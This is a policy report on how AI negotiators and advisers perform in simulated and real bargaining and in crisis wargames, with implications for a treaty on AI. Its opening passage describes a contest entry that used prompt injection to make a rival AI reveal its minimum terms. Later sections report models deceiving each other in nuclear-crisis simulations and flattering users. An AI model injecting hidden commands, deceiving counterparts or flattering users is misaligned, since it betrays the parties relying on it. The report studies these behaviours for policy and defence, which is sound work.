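The entry that won the largest share for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other AI reveal what terms it would accept. It then held out for those terms. The other negotiators rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with. The overall winner told its AI to prepare thoroughly, by setting its goals and limits and working out the other side's likely priorities, and to keep these notes private. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and still ranked in the top tenth for the share it won.

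The success of prompt injection may be the most important finding for diplomacy. A country's minimum terms are among its most valuable secrets, and an AI that knows them and reads the other side's drafts could be tricked into revealing them. Newer models may resist the tricks that worked on GPT-4o-mini, but a rival intelligence service would have far more time and skill than the contestants did. The competition is weaker evidence of who would do best in real talks, because its rankings rewarded speed and making a good impression, and a government might not care about either.

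### Agreements that deliver little

A signed deal can still be a bad one. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six imaginary countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade once a year for five years. The simulation turns each agreement into specific terms, rejects impossible ones and calculates how much the exporter can deliver. It then scores each country's economy on growth, prices, jobs and trade. All the AI negotiators used GPT-4o-mini.

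| Negotiator | Proposals agreed (per cent) | Final economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15 | 38.4 |
| Simple fixed rules | 35 | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75 | 57.1 |
| Language model with a memory of the talks | 80 | 60.2 |
| Language model that also learns from results | 85 | 68.8 |

Some deals failed because the two sides agreed on friendly but vague language about market access that the simulation could not turn into terms. Others were valid but promised goods that the exporter could not produce. An AI settlement could fail in the same way if a leading state promised several countries more chips than its factories could make.

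Kong and colleagues argue that how often negotiators reach agreement is a poor guide to the value of their deals. Their results partly support this. The negotiators rank in the same order on both measures, but the sizes of the gains differ. The basic language model reached agreement far more often than the fixed rules and scored about 10 points higher. The model that learned from results scored nearly 12 points higher still, with only a small rise in agreements.

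The learning version improved from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 repetitions of the five years. Governments will not negotiate the same settlement 20 times, so their negotiators would have to learn from simulations, which might not resemble the real world. Kong and colleagues designed the test and the winning negotiator together, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured that negotiator.

Both sides used the same underlying model in all these tests, so the results do not show what happens when one side has much better AI.

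### The board game Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy resembles international politics more than a house sale does. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiate in private and can break any promise. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. A later study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won mainly through good strategy and was worse than people at deceiving and persuading.

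Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics, such as building rapport, apologising and giving reasons, in messages between human players of the board game. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more territory that game year. Discussing specific moves correlated most strongly with gains (0.24). A statistical model based on the tactics and message length correctly predicted who would gain territory about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a simple guess.

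These links do not show that the tactics caused the success. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player who is doing well has more allies to write to. Li and colleagues also found that language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and extra training on human games brought the models closer to the human mix. In Diplomacy, every gain is someone else's loss, so the game does not test whether a player can find a deal that could leave everyone better off, which is the only reason a settlement on AI would be worth signing.

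### Playing national leaders

Early tests of AI in international crises were worrying, though the models tested are now long out of date. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, run imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made similar choices overall, but the models could be more aggressive. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Qwen2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Models often gave China and Russia more cautious advice than they gave the United States and Britain, which would matter if both sides in a negotiation asked the same model.

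*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. It used four training exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States, that American universities had run with groups of students. For each country or organisation, the students chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. The models matched the students' choices between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second.

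Each list had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. In the second round, the models matched the students about that often. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a situation grows more complicated. A simpler explanation is that the students saw and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the models were told to choose for both rounds at once. The comparison with students also doesn't measure whether a choice was wise.

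The models most often justified their choices by citing stability and avoiding escalation, which was the main theme in about a third of their explanations. Yet every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as the students did. A minister who read only the explanations could think the advice was more cautious than it was.

### War and messages in repeated games

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, two players either attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best result for a player is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by neither attacking, then both attacking, and last, being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini and Claude Sonnet played 320 games in all.

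| Version of the game | Games ending in war (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65.0 |
| Three players | 81.3 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100 |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5 |

When both players know which round is last, the game leads to war because neither has a reason to hold back in that round. If both expect an attack in the last round, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the start. This may be relevant to a pause on AI with a fixed end date, such as the five-year pause in Plan A. An AI adviser that reasoned this way might tell its government to cheat from the first day. But real governments have other reasons to keep an agreement, including their dealings with each other after it ends.

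The effect of messages looks encouraging for the new hotline between Washington and Beijing. Chupilkin's figures suggest that most of the reduction in wars came from players knowing they would be able to talk, rather than from what they said. Players could read a message only in the round after it was sent, and 33 of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first round, before players could read any. Wars in which both players attacked fell from 27 without messages to 7 with them, but one-sided attacks did not fall, with 25 before and 27 after.

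In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four small open-weight models in four games, using several descriptions of the setting, including international relations. They compared play with and without a non-binding sentence exchanged before each choice. The models changed their choice between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without these messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. They also earned more with messages.

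Much of this improvement comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, that were erratic without messages. They switched in more than nine rounds out of ten, even in a game where one choice was always better. For the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 8 and 15 percentage points. All four have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, so the result is very weak evidence about the systems a foreign ministry would use.

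In Chupilkin's game, attacking is also the better choice in any single round, whatever the other player does. Two nuclear powers face the opposite situation, because a war between them could be the worst result for both. The percentages measure how models respond to this game's rules, not how likely the models are to recommend war.

### Nuclear crises without concessions

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated crises between two nuclear-armed superpowers, with one model leading each side. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

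Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more severe one.

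GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. In games with no stated end, it was cautious and lost every time to the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change. But diplomats often negotiate against deadlines, and the difference is large enough that a government should test an AI adviser under time pressure before relying on it.

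The models also misled each other. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher stakes it usually did more. Like the car sellers who knew what buyers wanted, Gemini failed to act on the information it had. It correctly noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but still predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

The games show that models do not reliably become cautious just because the subject is nuclear war, but they do not establish that AI advisers would refuse to compromise in talks on a settlement. Every game ended with a winner, so a concession mostly meant losing ground, whereas in a real negotiation a state can get something in return. The games also had no human leaders, allies or voters.

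Results for each company's models vary so much between studies that it makes little sense to call any one company's models peaceful. The order of the three companies in Chupilkin's game is the exact reverse of their order in Payne's, though the two studies tested somewhat different versions of the models.

| Company | Games ending in war, Chupilkin (per cent) | Games with nuclear weapons used, Payne (per cent) | First-round choices matching students', Solopova and colleagues (per cent) |
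|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32.5 | 86 | 53 |
| Google | 85.0 | 79 | 54 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5, or 5.2 in the last two) | 96.3 | 64 | 46 |

A foreign ministry therefore could not choose a safe AI adviser from a single ranking. It would have to test each model on situations close to its own, and test it again after each update.

### Mediators and foreign ministries

Some organisations have tried AI on real conflicts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, for example, built a simulator for a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine. The simulator suggests terms that both sides might accept, based on hundreds of past peace treaties and news reports of each side's position. This could help negotiators find options they had overlooked. But public statements are a poor guide to what a government would privately accept, and a collection of past treaties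 leaves out deals that were never signed. Even if the two countries agreed to terms like the simulator's, it would be hard to tell whether other terms would have lasted longer.

The Institute for Integrated Transitions, which advises on peace negotiations, tested six chatbots in 2025 by asking for advice on conflicts in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. It scored them on the basics of good professional advice, such as asking about the situation first and explaining the risks, but not on whether following the advice would have helped end a war. The average score was about 27 out of 100, and the best chatbot, Gemini, scored about 38. The institute later found that short additional instructions improved the answers considerably, so the low scores partly reflect the lack of such instructions in the original test.

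Foreign ministries have disclosed mostly routine uses of AI. The US State Department gives its staff a chatbot, StateChat, to help draft, translate and summarise documents. The South China Morning Post reported in 2018 that China's foreign ministry was using an early system to assess the risks of overseas investment projects. More sensitive uses probably exist, since American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, but outsiders cannot tell how much AI influences any government's negotiating position.

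Pozniak and Sania recommend testing models on narrow tasks instead of measuring whether they are good at foreign policy. A model could list each party's interests, point out unclear clauses in a draft or track whether a country was complying, while an official remained responsible for each decision. Researchers could then compare officials who used the model with officials who did not. One test could give a model the American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 and check whether it identifies the mismatched terms and the missing definition of an incident.

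## What happens when one side has much better AI advisers?

An adviser gap is a difference in quality between the AI systems that advise or represent the parties to a negotiation. The United States and China would both have strong systems, while most other governments would have to rent or download theirs. No published experiment seems to have tested such a gap between governments. The evidence comes from sales of second-hand goods and simulated sales, where the better AI has usually got somewhat better terms for its user.

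### An office market run by AI

The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. AI agents then advertised the goods on the company's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

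Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know about the difference. Only one version, in which every agent used Opus, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

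In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Because the seller and buyer effects are almost equal, the price would hardly have changed if both sides had switched from Haiku to Opus. Telling an agent to haggle aggressively made no significant difference.

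Afterwards the participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, and Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The evidence on their overall results is less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, this could be chance or a real difference that some of them noticed. A loss of two or three dollars is also easy to miss. A government would study a treaty much more carefully, but it would find it harder to know what a better adviser could have obtained.

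### Blunders and bargaining power

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property, and found that older and weaker AI models got worse deals. They compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Sellers using a weaker model took in 9.5 per cent less on average and 14 per cent less in the worst case, while buyers using one paid about 2 per cent more. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. All the models are now out of date, and the percentages are based on only 39 sales.

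Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The companies' weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle models and none for the best. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so the losses came from mistakes rather than exploitation by a stronger opponent. Nearly all the mistakes came from two models that do not reason step by step before answering. A government could probably avoid most of them by using a recent reasoning model and checking the arithmetic separately.

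The stronger model got more of the gains even when neither side blundered. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent of the gains as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini got 35 per cent in that role. But the best models from different companies also got very different results against each other.

| Model | Share of gains as buyer (per cent) | Share of gains as seller (per cent) |
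|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 67 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60 | 27 |

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker is a better predictor of who gains than the model's rank. Their results show that a government cannot measure the gap between two AI advisers by comparing their positions in a general ranking. However, the study tested only the top models across companies, so it does not show that a weak Google model would beat a strong one from Alibaba.

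### How a gap could work between states

A treaty with ten open terms and three options for each has 59,049 possible versions. Human negotiators might compare a few dozen. A strong AI adviser could estimate what every version is worth to each side, identify those the other side would accept, and propose the one that best suits its own government.

A gap in the quality of AI advisers need not hurt the weaker side. In the earlier example, a leader and a follower who would get 60 and 20 without a deal split 100 into 70 and 30. If the leader's adviser finds a package worth 120 in total and takes two-thirds of the gain over no deal, the follower gets about 33 instead of 30. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports weak evidence of this effect from a trading game with 243 people. In games where players could let an AI take their turn, those who made all their own offers earned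 21.6 per cent more than people in earlier games without AI. The difference was not statistically significant after correction, and better players may have been more likely to make all their own offers.

*Choose Your Agent* also suggests that a better AI adviser can give a side less of an advantage than the gap in quality would imply. When the AI only made recommendations, players often ignored or changed them, and their groups did no better than groups without AI. A government might likewise gain very little from an excellent adviser if officials resist the advice.

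Better AI could also help a government estimate the least that the other side would accept, by combining speeches, budgets, trade figures and stolen documents. A leader that knows the follower would settle for 22 has little reason to offer 30. But in Fearon's theory, states sometimes fight because they misjudge each other's limits, so an accurate estimate could make a deal more likely as well as less equal. However, the models that Cosentino and colleagues tested seldom exploited what they knew about the other side, and those that Shah and colleagues tested often ignored their own bargaining strength.

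The most worrying use of a better AI adviser is probably in drafting. The clause that favoured the dollar at Bretton Woods looked like a bookkeeping detail, and a strong adviser could search for such clauses systematically. Suppose a proposed treaty strictly limits the training of new models, and the leading state's AI correctly predicts that most future progress will come from models that keep learning after release. The leading state could accept the limit at once and even ask for a stricter one. A trailing state with a weaker adviser might take this as a concession and discover its mistake years later.

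Governments could also use AI to win over voters, in their own country or the other side's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policy. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses. In a separate test, AI increased donations to a charity by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

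AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and it did no better than coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. People mostly could not tell its accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But the effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, so a government would gain most from a campaign just before a referendum or a vote on ratification. It would also have to get millions of people to talk to its AI, and the conversations in the study typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators or politicians, who might do better than debaters.

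### What skill cannot change

A better AI adviser can win a state better terms, but only within the range set by what each side would get without a deal. Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing a total of 100, and the follower would get 20 without a deal. The leader's adviser might push the follower's share down to 21, but not below 20. If the leader can raise what it would get without a deal to 75, the follower can get no more than 25, however good its adviser is. A weak state might therefore gain more from a second supplier of AI, or from chips on its own territory, than from a better adviser.

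Liang and Xu similarly compared the effects of patience and model strength. Each side's patience determined how much of a deal's value it lost with every round of delay. In the games between the two GPT models, changing which side was patient moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, from 26 to 67 per cent, while changing which side had the stronger model moved it by about 17 points. A follower that is falling further behind every month is like the impatient player, and good advice will not remove that time pressure.

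The range gives much less protection when the gains are enormous. In the earlier example, where AI raised the world's income tenfold, everyone outside the two leading states went from $60 trillion a year to $390 trillion if the three parties gained equally. If they would stay at $60 trillion without a deal, they would still be better off signing for $61 trillion. The difference between those two deals is about three times what the world produces today, and negotiating skill could decide who gets much of it.

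A state can use its outside option only if it knows how good that option is. Liang and Xu's weakest models signed contracts that were worse than no deal. A human government could make the same mistake if a rival convinced it that refusing to sign would be a disaster.

The state with the best AI adviser will probably also be in the best position if talks fail, because similar models can draft treaties and find flaws in foreign computer networks. If a state with weaker AI gets poor terms, it may be impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the negotiation itself rather than from its weaker position.

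### When the weaker side refuses to sign

A government that knows the other side has better AI advisers may refuse any agreement it cannot fully check. Suppose a complex agreement would give this government a payoff of 30 if it contains no hidden trap and 15 if it does, while no deal would give it 20. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of a trap is above two in three. If the other side was offering an honest agreement, it would then get 60 instead of the 70 it would have got from the deal, so having the better adviser would have left it 10 worse off.

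People may also be harder on a party that they believe is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which groups of three divided 12 points. Every player was human, but the researchers presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18 per cent less. The gap was about the same when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a person. Most of it came from worse terms within agreements, not from being left out of them. The players were Americans recruited online and the stakes were tiny, so diplomats might behave differently. Still, a government would have some reason to keep its AI out of sight and have a person speak for it.

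Simpler terms would make a trap harder to hide. A promise to deliver a fixed share of each year's new chips is much easier to check than a formula based on profits, capability tests and exchange rates. But a simple agreement leaves out some useful trades. Suppose that in the example this reduces the total from 100 to 92, and the two states again share the gain equally. The leader would get 66 and the follower 26. The follower should prefer this to the complex agreement if it thinks the chance of a trap is above about 27 per cent, and the leader should prefer the simple agreement to none.

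Slow ratification would help the side with weaker AI. If its models are six months behind, then a year after signing it should be able to examine the text with a better model than the one the leading side used to write it. This fails if the leading side drafted the treaty with a secret model that was much further ahead. A long delay would also let the effects of a persuasion campaign fade before the vote. But the balance of power may shift while parliaments deliberate, and terms based on computing power could be out of date before they take effect. A short treaty with a slow vote is probably safer than a long one that negotiators keep revising as the technology changes.

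### Can a state trust a borrowed adviser?

The side with better AI advisers has a reason to lend the other side a good one, since both lose if the other side is afraid to sign. But the borrowed adviser might favor the lender. If it runs on the lender's computers, the lender might also read the borrower's questions and learn its minimum terms. The advice could also be poor. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) warns that states could export AI agents with weaker planning abilities than the ones they keep at home.

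The follower could test a borrowed model by giving it the same draft twice, once with the countries' names swapped. More timid advice for the follower would be a sign of bias. The follower could also compare the answers with those of a model from another country. These checks would catch a crude bias, but perhaps not one that appeared only on a few important clauses.

Both states could use identical copies of one model, each on its own computers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a similar idea for markets, where credentials would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Between states, however, nobody could stop the one with more advanced AI from secretly consulting a better model. Identical models also do not guarantee equal terms. When two copies of Qwen3-Max bargained in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer took 91 per cent of the gains.

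A government could keep its questions secret by running an open-weight model on its own computers. As Sharp and colleagues point out, it would then need enough chips and engineers to use the model well, and a richer state could run many more copies at once. A downloaded model could also contain a hidden bias. The best open models are some months behind the leading American ones, but the mid-level models that Liang and Xu tested almost never accepted a loss-making contract. A slightly weaker adviser may therefore protect a state from disastrous terms, though not from mediocre ones.

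### Legal aid at the World Trade Organization

Poor countries already share an adviser in one field, trade law. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL), an independent body in Geneva, has helped developing countries with the rules of the World Trade Organization since 2001. It gave 201 legal opinions to 36 countries in 2025 and has given more than 4,140 since it began. Some of this work prevents disputes, because a government can find out whether a planned measure is legal before adopting it.

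There is good evidence that legal skill matters in trade. *Does Legal Capacity Matter?* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2008) examined 1,321 investigations into whether foreign firms were selling goods unfairly cheaply. Countries with more legal capacity, meaning skilled and experienced trade officials, were more likely to challenge these investigations at the WTO and less likely to face them. If AI advisers had a similar effect, a good one would protect a state partly by deterring others from acting against it. The same researchers also asked WTO delegations why the largest members do well in disputes, and 88 per cent named legal capacity while 48 per cent named market power (*Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement*, 2007).

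However, *Developing Country Success in WTO Disputes* finds that legal capacity does not predict whether developing countries win once a case reaches a panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court. This may differ from the more encouraging result partly because of how legal capacity is measured, since Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009) found that the usual measures had little connection with their own. Both results could also be right if the main obstacle is starting a case. Davis and Bermeo (2009) argue in *Who Files?* that high start-up costs keep developing countries from using the system, and that experience of one case makes the next more likely.

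An advisory centre for AI talks could employ lawyers and engineers and run a strong model on its own computers. It would spare each small state the cost of building its own team, and would keep a record of what the leading states had tried in earlier negotiations. It would do little for China, which would be unlikely to share its negotiating position with an international office. The centre would also need money and a model, and the countries best able to supply them would often be negotiating against the states it advised.

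Lawyers at the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) mostly interpret rules that governments have already agreed, within a system that can rule against a powerful country. That system has partly broken down. The WTO's Appellate Body still cannot hear appeals, because members have not agreed on replacements since its last judge's term ended in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A country that loses a case can therefore leave it unresolved by appealing, and better legal advice cannot prevent that.

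## Would AI-advised leaders bargain better or worse?

Good AI advice would probably help leaders most when they fail to agree because they lack information, such as what the other side wants or which deals are possible. It would help much less when one side expects the other to become strong enough to break the deal. Nobody has published a test of this on leaders in real talks, so the evidence comes from military cadets, online volunteers and AI systems that bargain with each other.

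### A mediator that knows both sides' limits

Governments hide their minimum terms because a rival that knew them would offer no more. A mediator could hear each side's minimum in confidence and propose a deal that meets both. Human mediators already do this, but an AI could compare far more combinations of terms.

In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by having two copies of a model trade two kinds of goods. Copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 98 per cent of the possible joint gains when each knew only how the other ranked the goods, but 91 per cent when each knew the other's exact values. With exact values, they more often made counteroffers that raised their own share and shrank the total. But when a mediator received the exact values and aimed for the largest total, the results were close to the maximum.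 Governments might therefore tell a mediator their exact limits and tell each other only their priorities.

In that experiment the mediator always had the true values, but governments might lie about theirs. Suppose a leader would accept as little as 65 out of 100 and a follower as little as 25, which leaves 10 to share. If each adds 8 to its stated limit in the hope of a better deal, the limits add up to 106 and the mediator will report that no deal is possible. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller who may both lie about their limits. A mediator also could not tell whether a government's claims about its secret models were true unless someone inspected the models.

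Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediation on people. Volunteers played an online seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by an AI. The mediator could see both sides' priorities. As mediator, GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for human mediators. Talks failed 47 per cent of the time with the AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human mediator, but these differences could be due to chance. The human mediators were also untrained volunteers, so the study provides little evidence of how an AI would compare with an experienced diplomat.

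AI can also help when the main prize is hard to divide, by finding other things to trade for it. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, exact knowledge of the other side's values became an advantage when there were ten goods instead of two. With ten goods, it raised the share of possible gains that copies of GPT-5.1 achieved from 64 to 80 per cent. Talks on AI would cover at least ten items, including chips, inspections and income. Only one state can be first to superintelligence, but an AI adviser might find a package that the other state would accept in exchange for coming second, if it trusted the first to deliver.

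### Forecasts, flattery and shared mistakes

Leaders also misjudge what their rivals will do. The Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats* suggests that a simulator could play a diplomat's counterpart and expose mistaken assumptions, but warns that models struggle with unspoken signals and do not reliably capture political red lines. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models the news at successive points in the 2026 war with Iran. The models reasoned well about why NATO was unlikely to join as an alliance, but disagreed about what individual governments would do, partly because they weighed politicians' statements differently. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 thought Claude's nuclear threats were a mistake, but they were part of a deliberate plan to escalate.

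Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models with the users of a forecasting website on 568 questions. The users were clearly more accurate, but the models were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may have closed the gap. The three models came from different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This similarity may last longer than the accuracy gap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

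A government that asks several models for a second opinion therefore learns less than it might think. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that ten copies of one model provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same calculation, Spiro's three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be equivalent to about two. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could cause several ministries and allies to fail in the same way, and that secrecy makes it hard to know how many of them rely on the same systems.

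If rival governments used the same model, its errors might make agreement easier. States can fail to agree because each expects to win a war. If the model gave both governments the same odds, such as 60 to 40 in favor of one of them, they could find a deal even if those odds were wrong. But the deal might not last once they learned the true odds, and both might have missed the same loophole in the text. The benefit also disappears if the model gives each side the estimate that side hopes for.

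AI models often give people the answers they want to hear. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models endorsed users' behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), included an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version felt 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a neutral one, and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The flattering answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Users rated them higher in quality and considered both versions equally objective.

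A president who asked such a model whether China's demands were unreasonable might come away less willing to compromise. But the study compared the models with advice columnists and strangers on the internet, who had nothing to gain from flattery. A president's staff do have something to gain, so AI might not flatter much more than the advisers a leader already has. Simple precautions also help. The Stanford researchers found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical, and Fortune (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models flattered less when users turned their statements into questions.

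### Compromise texts and opposition at home

A leader who reaches a deal abroad may still lose the vote on it at home. The best-known attempt to use AI to find wording that people with opposing views can accept is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

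1. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions like votes in an election.
4. The members rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for another vote.

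*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) says the experiment, published in 2024, involved 5,734 people in Britain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave minorities more weight than their numbers alone would have.

Diplomats already negotiate by revising drafts. In 1978 American mediators took Egypt and Israel through 23 drafts in 13 days at Camp David. An AI could produce that many in a minute and estimate how every senator would react to each one. But a statement that most people like is useless if one government with a veto rejects it. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements for groups to agree on, tried a rule that considered only the least satisfied person. That rule would suit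 a treaty better, but it would also reward a government for exaggerating its objections.

Later projects have extended the idea. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence even when the number of possible texts is unlimited. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, since few people have time to read and respond to every draft.

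Much opposition to an AI settlement would come from conflicting interests, which better wording cannot remove. A company that would lose billions under a limit on training, for example, would still oppose the limit. Drafts that aim for consensus may also become vague on the point in dispute. Voters may also dislike the use of AI in negotiations. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it.

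### Haste and over-reliance

AI could give leaders more time to think by doing days of analysis in minutes, but it could also lead them to decide just as quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that AI got targeting information to senior American commanders in the Iran war in minutes, instead of the hours or days it used to take. If one government answers proposals that fast, the other may feel pressure to keep up.

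Erdogan and colleagues' results suggest that short negotiations can produce lopsided deals. When copies of GPT-6 Sol had access to each other's limits and could exchange only one offer and one reply, the copy that made the offer took nearly everything. On a scale where 1 is an equal split, these deals scored 0.06, compared with 0.83 when the copies could exchange six messages. Copies of Grok 4.7 still reached lopsided deals with six messages, so longer negotiations don't always help. Governments could still agree on a minimum wait between an offer and its acceptance, which would be a small burden.

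Leaders in a hurry may also accept advice without checking it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice that might be wrong, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew the least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. A minister who uses chatbots every day but has never studied how they fail may belong to the middle group, which changed its answers most often.

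Training seems to help. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, but judging by the number of trials, this seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

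Too little trust can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the computer's correct identification of the plane. Neither experiment closely resembles a negotiation, because the participants could check the aircraft against a guide, while a president has no similar way to check what Beijing will accept.

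### Commitment, and advisers with other aims

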